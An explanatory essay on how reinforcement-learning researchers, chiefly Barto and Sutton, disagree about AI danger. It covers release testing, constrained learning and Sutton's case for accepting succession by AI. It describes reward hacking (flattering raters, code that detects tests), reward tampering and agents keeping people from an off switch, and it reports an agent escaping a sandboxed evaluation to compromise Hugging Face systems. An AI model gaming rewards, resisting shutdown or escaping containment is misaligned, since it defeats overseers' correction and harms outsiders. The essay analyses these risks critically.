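# How reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about the danger of AI

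## What is reinforcement learning, and who disagrees about its dangers?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical reward. The system, called an agent, receives observations and takes actions, which affect what it observes next. Researchers used the method to train AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017. Chatbots such as ChatGPT first learn to predict human text and are later trained with reinforcement learning. The Association for Computing Machinery gave its Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for developing the field's foundations in work that began in the 1980s (ACM 2025).

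The people who built reinforcement learning disagree about how dangerous the systems it produces could become. Some expect different things to happen, some judge the same outcome differently, and some mean different things by "danger". Much of the argument concerns one part of reinforcement learning, the reward.

### How an agent learns from reward

Most machine learning uses examples that come with the right answers. A program that sorts photographs, for instance, trains on pictures that people have labelled. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reward or a penalty "rather than instructions about what you should have done," as Sutton explained in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM.

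Learning runs in a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its environment, meaning everything outside itself, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, together with a new observation, and the loop starts again. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

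Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return after time t, each R is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

For example, a robot might earn one point for each empty bottle it collects in an office building. Two bottles are one step to its left, a canteen with 10 is six steps to its right, and the trip ends at whichever place it reaches. Going left gives a return of 2. Going right gives five rewards of zero and then 10, which the discount rate γ reduces to γ⁵ × 10. If γ is 0.9, that is about 5.9, and the canteen is the better choice. If γ is 0.5, it is about 0.3, and the two nearby bottles are better. The choice flips at a γ of roughly 0.72. Only the discount rate changes between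 these cases, so whoever sets it decides how far ahead the robot benefits from looking.

The robot does not know any of this at the start, and the reward arrives only at the end of the walk, so it needs a way to learn that the first step to the right was a good one. Barto and Sutton's best-known answer is temporal difference learning. The robot keeps an estimate of the value of each place. After every step, it moves the estimate for the place it just left toward the sum of the reward it received and the discounted estimate for the place it reached. If all estimates begin at zero, the first trip to the canteen raises only the estimate for the last place before it. A later trip raises the estimate for the place before that. With enough trips (and γ at 0.9), the estimates settle at 10 for the last place, 9 for the one before, then 8.1, and so on back to 5.9 at the start. *A Rewarding Line of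 Work*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the same procedure lets a chess program learn from single moves, because a move that raises the predicted chance of winning counts as an immediate reward.

A robot that finds the two bottles first and always repeats what has worked will never discover the canteen. To find it, the robot has to try actions that look worse than the best one it knows, which researchers call exploration. An agent that learns in the real world will therefore sometimes do things whose results nobody has seen before.

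### Where the reward comes from

In a game, the rules determine the reward, with a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss. The program can play against itself for as long as the computers run. Reinforcement learning has worked so well in games partly because the reward is almost the same as the goal.

Chatbots have no final score to serve as a reward, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare or grade a model's answers. Developers then usually train a second model to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. ACM describes the purpose as capturing human expectations. But the reward is a prediction of what raters would approve, so it can misrepresent an answer's quality if raters misjudge the answer or the second model mispredicts their judgement.

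Mathematics and programming allow automatic checks. A program can compare the model's final answer with a known solution, pass a proof to proof-checking software, or run the model's code against tests. These checks are inexpensive and consistent, and developers use them heavily to train large language models that write out many intermediate steps before answering. Sutton accepts that language models use the tools of reinforcement learning in this way, but he told Communications of the ACM that people are mistaken to call the resulting process "reasoning".

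The reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each situation or action earns. It is easy to confuse with the reward channel, which is the whole path by which reward reaches the agent. For a Go program the channel is a small piece of code, while for a chatbot it includes the raters, the software that records their choices and the model that predicts those choices.

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning places the calculation of reward outside the agent and assumes that the agent cannot change it at will. This assumption is safe for a simulated board game, but less obviously so when the agent acts in the same building, or on the same computer network, as the equipment that produces its reward. Engineers then have to make the assumption true, and researchers disagree about whether they could do so for a very capable agent.

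### Why designers may not get what they meant

A reward function is a stand-in for what somebody wants, and the agent learns from the stand-in. Suppose the owner of the bottle robot wants a tidy office and awards a point for each bottle that drops into the bin. If the building contains 12 bottles, ordinary collecting can earn 12 points. But if the robot can knock the bin over, it can collect the same bottles again and again for more points. At some point during exploration the bin will fall, high rewards will follow, and the algorithm, working as designed, will strengthen the behaviour that led to them.

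The owner can add a penalty for knocking over the bin, but the robot might then learn to take half-full bottles from people's desks. Each correction deals with a case somebody has thought of, while the owner's wish includes many conditions that nobody wrote down because a human cleaner would take them for granted.

This is hard to avoid. Reinforcement learning is useful when designers do not know the best way to do a task, but that also means they cannot list in advance every bad way of scoring well. Some surprises are welcome, since an unexpected route to high reward can be a better solution.

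Reward hacking is when an agent earns reward by satisfying the letter of the measure but not its purpose. A chatbot can do this by flattering raters who like to hear that they are right, and a coding model can do it by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected output without solving the problem. In reward tampering, which older texts often call "wireheading", the agent changes the process that produces the reward. The bottle robot would be tampering if it altered the counter that tallies its points. A more careful reward function may stop the trick with the bin, but it gives no protection by itself if the robot can rewrite the counter.

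### The researchers and where they worked

The oldest of the groups formed at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the late 1970s. A. Harry Klopf, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, believed that neurons behave like hedonists and seek rewards, and the Air Force paid for a project to examine the idea. Barto arrived as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. Sutton, who had written to Klopf after finding his work in the Stanford library, came a year later and became Barto's first doctoral student. Most AI researchers then worked on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Barto told Communications of the ACM that he and Sutton had "the luxury of being able to be unfashionable". They later wrote the field's standard textbook.

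Barto stayed in Massachusetts and retired in 2012. Sutton worked in industrial laboratories before moving in 2003 to the University of Alberta, where he founded a reinforcement learning laboratory. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab with his colleague Khurram Javed. Jesse Cole (2026) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab concentrates on experiential learning, in which an agent learns from its own interaction with the world rather than from large existing datasets.

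Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. DeepMind called Sutton its "first ever advisor" when it announced a research office in Edmonton under his leadership, and nearly a dozen Alberta graduates had joined the company by then. David Silver, an Alberta graduate, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go* (2009), under Sutton and later led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. He has since left to run his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, the company's stated aim is to use reinforcement learning to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Sutton and Silver therefore both have a professional stake in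 the approach whose risks they are asked about.

Marcus Hutter and his students and co-authors came to the subject from mathematics. They study universal agents, idealised reward maximizers that consider every computable environment, and above all one called AIXI, which would need infinite computing power. Hutter worked at the research institute IDSIA in Switzerland and at the Australian National University, and *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* dates his move to DeepMind to 2019. Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Hutter's supervision, was already there. One chapter of the thesis turns Hutter's handwritten derivations into a new version of temporal difference learning, so this group was also working on Barto and Sutton's algorithm. Several of Hutter's co-authors write about safety, and ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Hutter, Marcus*,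 includes a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence that he wrote with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea.

The group around Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, studies reward by starting with human behaviour. Russell helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the usual problem by having a system try to work out what reward would explain someone's behaviour. This method is a natural starting point for people who doubt that anyone can write a complete reward function by hand.

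Many of these researchers share teachers and employers but disagree about the danger of AI. Barto asks for engineering discipline before release, while Sutton, his first student, wants people to accept being succeeded by AI.

### Four things "danger" can mean

In the simplest sense, danger means harm from products that companies release without enough testing. For example, the bottle robot might learn to move around in an empty building, then knock down a visitor in a crowded corridor on its first working day. A machine doesn't need great intelligence to cause an accident like this. Engineers know a good deal about preventing such accidents through realistic trials, limits on speed and force, and gradual release. Barto's warning is mainly about this kind of danger.

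A wrongly specified reward is a different problem, because the system may work exactly as its designers trained it to. Testing helps if the testers check the right thing, but the robot with the bin trick will score highly on a test that counts bottles in the bin. Greater ability can also make the problem worse, because a stronger learner is more likely to find a trick that a weak one might never find.

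Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The return formula shows why some researchers worry about it. A robot collects no more bottles once someone switches it off, so a policy that keeps people away from the switch can score higher than an otherwise identical one. The office robot cannot do this, and it has no model of the world in which the idea could arise. Two of the main factual questions in dispute are whether far more capable agents would have both the means and such a model, and whether training would lead them to use both.

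Another possibility is succession, the replacement of humans, in which power and leadership pass from people to AI systems or augmented humans. This could follow from a loss of control, or it could happen gradually and by consent, as people hand over one decision after another to systems that work as intended. Neither better testing nor a perfect reward function would prevent that gradual handover. Even an accurate forecast would not settle whether succession is a danger, because some people who expect it may welcome it.

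## What did Barto and Sutton warn about in 2025?

The Association for Computing Machinery announced Barto and Sutton's Turing Award on 5 March 2025, and both men gave interviews about it. Some news stories described them as alarmed about AI, some as thinking such alarm exaggerated, and some as disagreeing with each other.

The warning came from an interview that Barto and Sutton gave to the Financial Times. Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025) summarised the interview, and the German technology site heise reported more of it in *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*. Axios also interviewed the two men together for *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, as did the Associated Press (AP), whose account appeared in the Inquirer as *AI pioneers win computer science’s top prize* (2025). Sutton spoke alone to the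 Canadian technology site BetaKit for *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. The table separates each man's own remarks from the views that reporters credited to both.

| Interview | Barto | Sutton | Credited to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, via Slashdot | Releasing software to millions "without safeguards is not good engineering practice"; it is like testing a bridge by having people use it | Companies' story about artificial general intelligence is "hype" | A warning about unsafe deployment |
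| Axios | AI can improve life and society, "assuming sufficient caution is taken" | "I think it's a pivotal moment for our planet" | Current fears are overblown, though highly intelligent systems could cause upheaval |
| AP, via Inquirer | "You have to be cognizant of potential unexpected consequences" | Concerns about a threat to humanity are overblown (AP's paraphrase) | Nothing; AP reported a disagreement |
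| BetaKit | Took no part | "The doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown" | Nothing |

### From one man's complaint to a joint alarm

All the quoted words about safeguards and testing are Barto's. Slashdot credited them to him in its text, under a headline about both winners. Techmeme's *Turing winners Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton warn over unsafe AI deployment* attributed his sentence about safeguards to both men. Weatherbed, reporting for The Verge, and TechSpot's *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development* likewise attributed the bridge comparison to both.

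The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, where Sutton is a fellow, collected press headlines in *Rich Sutton awarded A.M. Turing Award for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). In one, Barto and Sutton "warn over unsafe deployment of AI models". A few lines below, Sutton calls doomers out of line.

Sutton may have agreed with part of the complaint in conversation. According to heise, both men objected to the pace of AI development and to the race between companies. But in his recorded criticism of the companies, Sutton dismissed their talk of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, as hype. Someone can believe that companies oversell their products without believing that the products are dangerous. In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) urged people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety", which makes it unlikely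 that he would join a warning about AI safety.

Axios reported that both men thought fears about AI were overblown, which fits Sutton well but Barto less so. The claim is Axios's paraphrase, and the remark by Barto that follows it is about caution. AP, which interviewed the two men together, reported that Barto disagreed when Sutton dismissed concerns about a threat to humanity. Barto probably doubts the more dramatic predictions but still thinks that companies release their products carelessly, which would make the two accounts compatible. This reading rests on a few short quotations.

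Sutton told BetaKit that he dislikes the term "AI safety" and that his biggest fear is AI becoming a scapegoat for the world's problems. But he said that he would not work on military AI and that people shouldn't be eager to build AI that projects force. He also put the chance of human-like AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, so his calm has more to do with his argument that people should accept succession than with a belief that powerful AI is far away.

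### What a bridge engineer would ask for

Barto had published the reasoning behind the bridge remark six years earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning*, an article for AI Magazine (Barto, 2019). He treated badly specified rewards as one case of an old problem with optimisation. King Midas, for example, asked for a golden touch, and his food and his daughter turned to gold. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made the same point with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener wrote that the paw "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Barto noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom also discusses the problem, in what Barto called a "broadside" about the dangers of AI.

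Barto himself writes more calmly about perverse results. They matter little in a simulation, where reinforcement learning had its best-known successes up to 2019, but a great deal once an agent acts in a physical environment with people in it. Barto wanted designers to make sure that such an agent does no harm "both during and after learning". He was somewhat reassured that engineers and architects have used optimisation for hundreds of years and have found ways to manage its risks, and that control engineers have long worked with automatic systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers of reinforcement learning therefore have "an obligation to adapt and extend best practices" from those older fields.

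Barto describes an old kind of danger that a competent profession can handle. He worries about wrongly specified rewards and untested products, but he does not treat either as a reason to expect AI to take over.

Before a bridge opens, engineers work out the loads it must carry, test the materials, add a margin of safety and post a weight limit. A developer following the same practice would test a system in realistic conditions before releasing it to the public, add safeguards for faults that the tests miss, and tell users where the test results stop applying. For the bottle robot, the developer might include a notice that nobody has tested it near stairs.

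The comparison with bridges is weaker in two ways. Engineers can calculate much of a bridge's strength from its design, but nobody can predict from a language model's design how it will answer every request. Developers have to test a sample of its behaviour and hope that the sample is representative. A bridge also changes little after it is built, whereas an agent that keeps learning after release may soon differ from the version that passed the tests. This matters especially for the experiential learning that Sutton favours.

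### A limit that an algorithm can check

Barto helped to build something like a posted weight limit. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a paper in Science with Barto among its co-authors, described algorithms that let a user define unacceptable behaviour and set a ceiling on its probability. The algorithm must satisfy this condition:

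Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, and a(D) is the solution, such as a policy, that the algorithm returns after training on D. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. The user chooses δ (delta), the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution.

The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a promising candidate and the rest to check, with standard statistical tests, whether the candidate is likely enough to respect the limit. If the evidence is too weak, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

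Suppose the owner of the bottle robot refuses any new policy that bumps into people more often than the present one, and sets δ at 0.05. The present policy causes a collision on 4% of days, and a candidate that collects more bottles would cause one on 6%. Then g is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, which is above zero. The algorithm has to estimate these rates, so it can make a mistake, but its chance of returning a policy that causes collisions more often than the present one is at most 5%. A policy that passes may still cause collisions on 4% of days, because the owner asked only that collisions become no more frequent.

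The team tried the method on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy was a rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the undesirable behaviour was an increase in low blood sugar, which can kill. They compared the method with a standard algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar. The standard algorithm returned the policy it predicted would perform best, which often made low blood sugar more common. The constrained algorithm never chose such a policy in 200 trials, and it could find safe improvements with one to five months of data.

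The researchers also used records from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades too high for men and too low for women. The new method limited this difference, keeping the two groups' average errors within 0.05 of each other with a probability of about 95%.

The diabetes result is a good argument for Barto's approach, because a penalty in the reward was not enough and a separate check was. But it came from a simulator, and the team offered it as a proof of principle. They also stated that the method does not deal with "undesirable behavior that the user never considered". It could stop the robot from bumping into people more often, but not from knocking over the bin until somebody thought to forbid that. The method therefore does not cover the "unexpected consequences" that Barto raised with AP.

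### "I don't have a prescription for it"

In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an interview for IBM, Brodsky asked Barto about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Barto called it "a non-trivial problem." He hoped that reinforcement learning could help AI take on its users' values, but added, "I don't have a prescription for it."

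Civil engineers have methods for working out whether a bridge will stand. Barto is asking AI companies to take similar care, but some of the methods they would need do not exist yet. Applied strictly, his standard would keep some systems off the market until somebody invents those methods.

Barto suggests pursuing reinforcement learning with several reward functions, called multi-criterion reinforcement learning, which he told Brodsky is "really quite important". Human motivation comes from mechanisms that evolved over millions of years, and different parts of the brain probably receive different signals.

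Whether several rewards make an agent safer depends on how the designer combines them. The robot's owner could give one point for each bottle and take away five for each collision. Adding the two scores produces a single reward again, and a policy with six more bottles and one more collision scores higher. The owner could instead set a limit on collisions that applies regardless of the number of bottles, as in the insulin experiment. Separate signals at least let the designer make that choice.

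Barto also told Communications of the ACM that he expects the field to move toward many learners, each with its own rewards. These learners might reward each other for progress toward a common goal, or their interests might conflict. A developer who tested each learner alone would still not know how they behave together.

Barto also does not share the ambition of the largest AI companies. "I don't see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal," he told Brodsky, and he distinguished that goal from the scientific one of understanding how human intelligence works. He praised specific uses, such as medical treatment plans and robots that assist people with disabilities. Narrow products like these are also easier to test, because the designer can describe the conditions in which they will work. According to heise, Barto also said that he did not agree with the motive of building huge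 data centres and then charging people to use the software.

Yet Barto does not think the technology will stay narrow. On 12 June 2026, he told the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference by video link that reinforcement learning would be central to truly autonomous, self-improving AI. He also suggested that combining findings about the brain's reward system with deep reinforcement learning might point to the next advances (Liu, 2026, *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*). If he is right, release testing will become harder, because a developer would have to vouch for versions of a system that do not exist yet.

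Barto has not campaigned on the bridge remark. His October 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, is mainly a case for public funding of basic research, and it mentions the risks of trial and error in the real world in one clause near the end. The abstract for his Columbia University lecture that month, *What is So Interesting About Reinforcement Learning?* (Barto, 2025), covers history, algorithms and dopamine.

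### How well does the complaint fit release practice?

Chatbots that confidently state falsehoods are the most familiar case. Sutton agreed with BetaKit that people should be afraid of users believing what tools like ChatGPT tell them. But he said "it's a problem with people being gullible," not really a problem with the technology.

The two men's attitudes lead to different practices here. If gullible users are at fault, the remedy is to inform them better. But an engineer would normally treat a predictable user mistake as something to design for, just as a bridge builder assumes that some drivers will ignore the weight limit. Developers knew about the false answers when they released the products, so the fault was not "unexpected". Barto's complaint applies to it directly, at least where the only protection is a small-print reminder to check the answers.

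An incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, running on a combination of the company's models, escaped a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached outside infrastructure and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced some of its usual restrictions so that researchers could see what the underlying models could do. Brinsa adds that the models were taking part in a test of hacking ability and had not developed a political agenda of their own.

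OpenAI was doing part of what Barto asks for, since it was measuring a dangerous ability in what it took to be a closed setting, but the test itself caused harm. In 2019, Barto demanded that an agent do no harm during learning as well as after it. That standard extends naturally to evaluation, and the containment failed it. Testing before release is not enough for an agent that can act on a computer network. The developer also needs a test site that will hold the agent, which is hard to build because the agent is skilled at finding unknown vulnerabilities.

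The incident also shows that Barto's sentence, read literally, is too strong a description of the companies of 2026. OpenAI ran evaluations and normally restricted its models, so it was not working "without safeguards". A fairer complaint is that the safeguards were too weak to contain the systems.

In a May 2026 workshop paper on the website of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, researchers argued that the failures now visible in deployed AI agents are instances of problems formalised in reinforcement learning decades ago. If they are right, companies can't fairly claim that nobody saw these types of failure coming, and Barto's appeal to existing practice is stronger. But even people who study reward hacking, and know that an agent may find a trick, can miss a particular one, such as the trick with the bin.

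### Faults that appear only in wide use

The best reply to Barto is that some faults are too rare for any practical test to find. Suppose a developer checks 30,000 conversations with a chatbot and finds no serious fault. If those conversations resemble later use, the developer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1 in 10,000. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day could still produce nearly 1,000 serious faults daily. To be equally confident of no more than one a day, the developer would need about 30 million conversations without a serious fault. Real users also make requests that no tester would think of.

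The reply is correct about rare faults, but it is no excuse for common ones, which a modest trial will find. It also doesn't cover every rare fault, because testers can search for the worst cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

Staged release is a compromise. A developer might offer a system to 1,000 people, then to 100,000, and then to everyone, pausing at each stage to look for problems. This lets the developer learn from real use while exposing fewer people to faults before they can be fixed. Software has an advantage over bridges because a company can quickly withdraw or repair every copy.

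A staged release still tests the system on its users, though the early stages involve fewer people, who may have agreed to the risk. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will probably stay hidden until the last stage. Some harms also go unreported. For example, people who enjoy a chatbot's flattery are unlikely to complain about it to the developer.

Barto's 2019 article contains a useful test for when learning from use is acceptable. He made an exception for settings, such as games, where "one can tolerate the worst that can happen". A small first release of a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong would pass that test. An agent with internet access may not, even if few people use it, because it can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, as happened at Hugging Face.

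## Why does Sutton want people to accept succession by AI?

Sutton expects power to pass from humans to AI systems or augmented humans, and he thinks people should welcome this. He made similar arguments before chatbots became popular. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, an interview from about 2017, he called AI "the natural continuation of what humans are" and blamed fear of it on people's "long history of being scared of newcomers". In a talk summarised in Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he urged researchers to understand intelligence well enough to create beings more intelligent than people, or to become such beings themselves.

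At a conference in Toronto in 2023, Sutton asked whether advanced AI systems should always be tools or whether some might be more like citizens, and he suggested that they could become our "successors", according to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?* That July, in a video talk called *AI Succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he argued that people should prepare for succession and not fear it.

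Sutton returned to the theme after winning the Turing Award. In May 2025 he told an Edmonton audience to face AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. In September he gave a Shanghai conference four reasons for expecting succession, and he explained them to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month in the interview *Richard Sutton*. The abstract for his February 2026 talk at UCLA calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

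These talks combine a prediction that succession will happen with a judgement that it would be good.

### The four steps

Sutton gave Patel the prediction as an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
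4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

**No unified authority** governs the world today, but stopping one technology doesn't require agreement on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. AI is a harder case, because it promises far more profit than refrigerants did and because software is easy to copy and hide. Even so, this step in Sutton's argument has to hold until somebody builds superintelligence, and the dates he predicts for that leave time for governments to change their minds.

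**Intelligence will be understood.** Sutton acknowledges that nobody has managed this yet. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, he described his proposed design, OaK ("options and knowledge"). An OaK agent would notice features of its surroundings, set itself the goal of bringing each one about, learn how to do so, and learn to predict the results. Sutton compared this to a baby trying to get a toy to repeat a sound. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said the core of such an agent might fit into "five pages of code", but "we don't have it yet". Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget old knowledge or lose the ability to learn, and Sutton said the field had needed a remedy for 40 years. He was more optimistic in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he called the forgetting "totally curable".

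These difficulties are a reason to expect delay but little reason to expect permanent failure, since animal brains already learn throughout life.

A bigger problem is that engineers might understand all five pages of code and still be unable to read the knowledge that an agent builds up from years of experience. They could then create superintelligence without understanding the mind they had made. Sutton's prediction could still come true, because it only requires somebody to build the system. But his optimism would be harder to justify, because he praises designed minds to Patel as "intelligence that we do understand how it works".

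**AI will pass the human level.** I expect most AI researchers who accept the previous step will find this one easy to accept.

Programs for chess and Go went straight past the best human players. Sutton also told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas developers could copy what one AI has learned into the next. People could still decide to stop at the human level, but somebody would have to enforce that decision, so this step in the argument depends on there being no unified authority.

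**Power flows to the most intelligent.** Human societies offer weak evidence for this. Physicists do not usually command armies, and wealth and office depend on inheritance, law, luck and allies as well as intelligence. Sutton remarked to Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, and the people who do have that influence did not get it by being the most intelligent. Comparing species gives him better evidence. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests.

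Power could also move by delegation. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI system set its prices and routes, and takes customers from a rival that relies on human managers. The rival then has to do the same or close. After enough rounds of this, people would make few of the decisions, even if no AI system had sought power. But the companies' owners might keep the profits and the right to switch the systems off, and power would then have moved to them. Sutton's conclusion allows for this because it includes succession to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", which makes his prediction more likely to be right but also much vaguer.

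Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, questioned the link between intelligence and dominance in his response to Sutton in Toronto. He said that people who fear extermination by smarter beings forget that there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". Rifat reported that Sutton agreed and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. This agreement is awkward for the fourth step, because if intelligence does not bring dominance, Sutton needs another reason, perhaps delegation, to expect the most intelligent agents to end up with the power.

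Agüera y Arcas's reading of history is also too comforting. Humans have driven many species to extinction, mostly by hunting them or taking their land, and seldom because they wanted the species gone. People who worry about AI often fear that it could be similarly indifferent to humans.

### Does "inevitable" follow?

If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That makes the conclusion likely, but well short of inevitable.

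Sutton can answer that he set no deadline. If the chance of succession in any one year is p, the chance that it happens within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, this comes to 87% after a century and 99.8% after three centuries. If p never falls, succession will almost certainly happen eventually. But if better institutions halved p every decade, starting from 2%, the chance that succession would ever happen would be about one in three. Calling succession inevitable therefore assumes that people cannot keep reducing the odds, which the four steps do not show.

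The Toronto discussion ended close to this point. According to Rifat, the participants agreed, among other things, that technological progress can look inevitable, but history contains unforeseen downturns, so individual decisions can matter.

Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion. He added that succession covers many possible futures, and Sutton had already said that some could be bad. Even if some form of succession is bound to happen, people may still influence which form it takes.

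### Pride, fear and the point of view of the universe

Sutton gave Patel two main reasons for thinking positively about succession. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so succeeding would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also asked Patel to consider succession from the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. "I think we should be proud," Sutton said of this last transition. He describes humans, animals and plants as replicators, which can copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas a designed mind could be changed deliberately and could design its own successors.

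Sutton's use of the word "proud" introduces a value judgment. Even if he is right about the stages, a later stage need not be better than an earlier one. An asteroid strike that ended complex life would open a new stage without improving anything. Sutton needs a further premise, perhaps that a universe with more intelligence is better even if humans lose by the change. He did not defend such a premise to Patel, and someone who cares most about happiness, justice or human relationships has no obvious reason to accept it.

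Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) rejects the appeal to the universe on the grounds that value is always value to someone, so nobody can rank humans and their successors from a cosmic vantage point. Sutton could best reply that AI systems might themselves be someone. In Toronto he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, which makes sense only if they have interests. If they do, their interests count alongside human ones, which would be a reason to treat them well or to think hard before creating them, but not by itself a reason to give them power over everybody else.

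A Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* groups Sutton with Google co-founder Larry Page among people untroubled by the possibility that AI might push humanity aside.

He regards fear as a major obstacle. At the September 2025 conference he said that certain organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI had "exaggerated and stoked" it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some people probably do benefit from it, but others, including Sutton, benefit from enthusiasm about AI, and neither group's motives settle how dangerous AI is. His older comparison with the fear of newcomers also doesn't show that fear of AI is unjustified. Fear of immigrants is often prejudice, but immigrants usually arrive with less power than the people already there, whereas peoples who met better-armed colonists had good reason to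 be afraid.

### Are AI systems our children?

Sutton told Patel that people can choose to call AI systems their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say "they're not us" and be horrified. He found it strange that such a strongly held feeling could be a choice. If it is a choice, though, the family relationship cannot be evidence that succession is good, because people would first need a reason to call AI systems offspring.

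The comparison might still be a reason to accept succession if AI systems resembled children in the ways that make parents willing to hand over to them. One of these is shared motivation. Children inherit much the same capacity for pain, pleasure and attachment as their parents, so they will probably want things their parents recognise. In the same interview, Sutton said of AI agents that "The reward function is arbitrary." A designer could give an agent human-like motives, but an agent would not necessarily have them just because humans designed it.

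Children are also weak for many years, so parents and teachers can correct them before they can do much damage. An AI system might learn faster than its teachers expect, and developers might copy it thousands of times before anybody notices a fault. When children do take over, laws and habits protect their aging parents. AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that relations between parents and children could be a model for healthy relations between very unequal beings, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. In Sutton's version, humans would end up as the elderly parents, dependent on the goodwill of stronger children, which makes the children's upbringing more important.

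Sutton is applying the comparison almost literally. His non-profit, the Openmind Research Institute, is working with a Chinese company on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where sturdy robots will learn by trial and error for months at a time. 金 (2026) reported in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the aim is to bring the robots to maturity and then guide them into human society, which they would serve. The project could show whether raising a robot gives it dependable habits, but it would reveal less about how the robot would behave if it no longer needed its teachers.

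### Cooperation without central control

Sutton's political argument is that societies flourish through decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, as buyers and sellers do in a market. He sees calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals as attempts at central control, and he finds them "eerily similar" to calls to control people through tariffs, sanctions and restrictions on speech. He thinks both come from fear. He admits that humans often "suck" at cooperation, as BetaKit reported, but he would rather improve it than replace it with control. In Toronto he added that humans and AI systems could live together with imperfectly aligned goals, as humans already do.

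The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that compete ruthlessly for resources. Human cooperation works partly because people need each other and nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Trade can help both sides even when one is better at everything, but the gain may be tiny. If an AI system can do a translator's daily work for $2, a human translator may still find customers at $2 a day but be unable to live on it.

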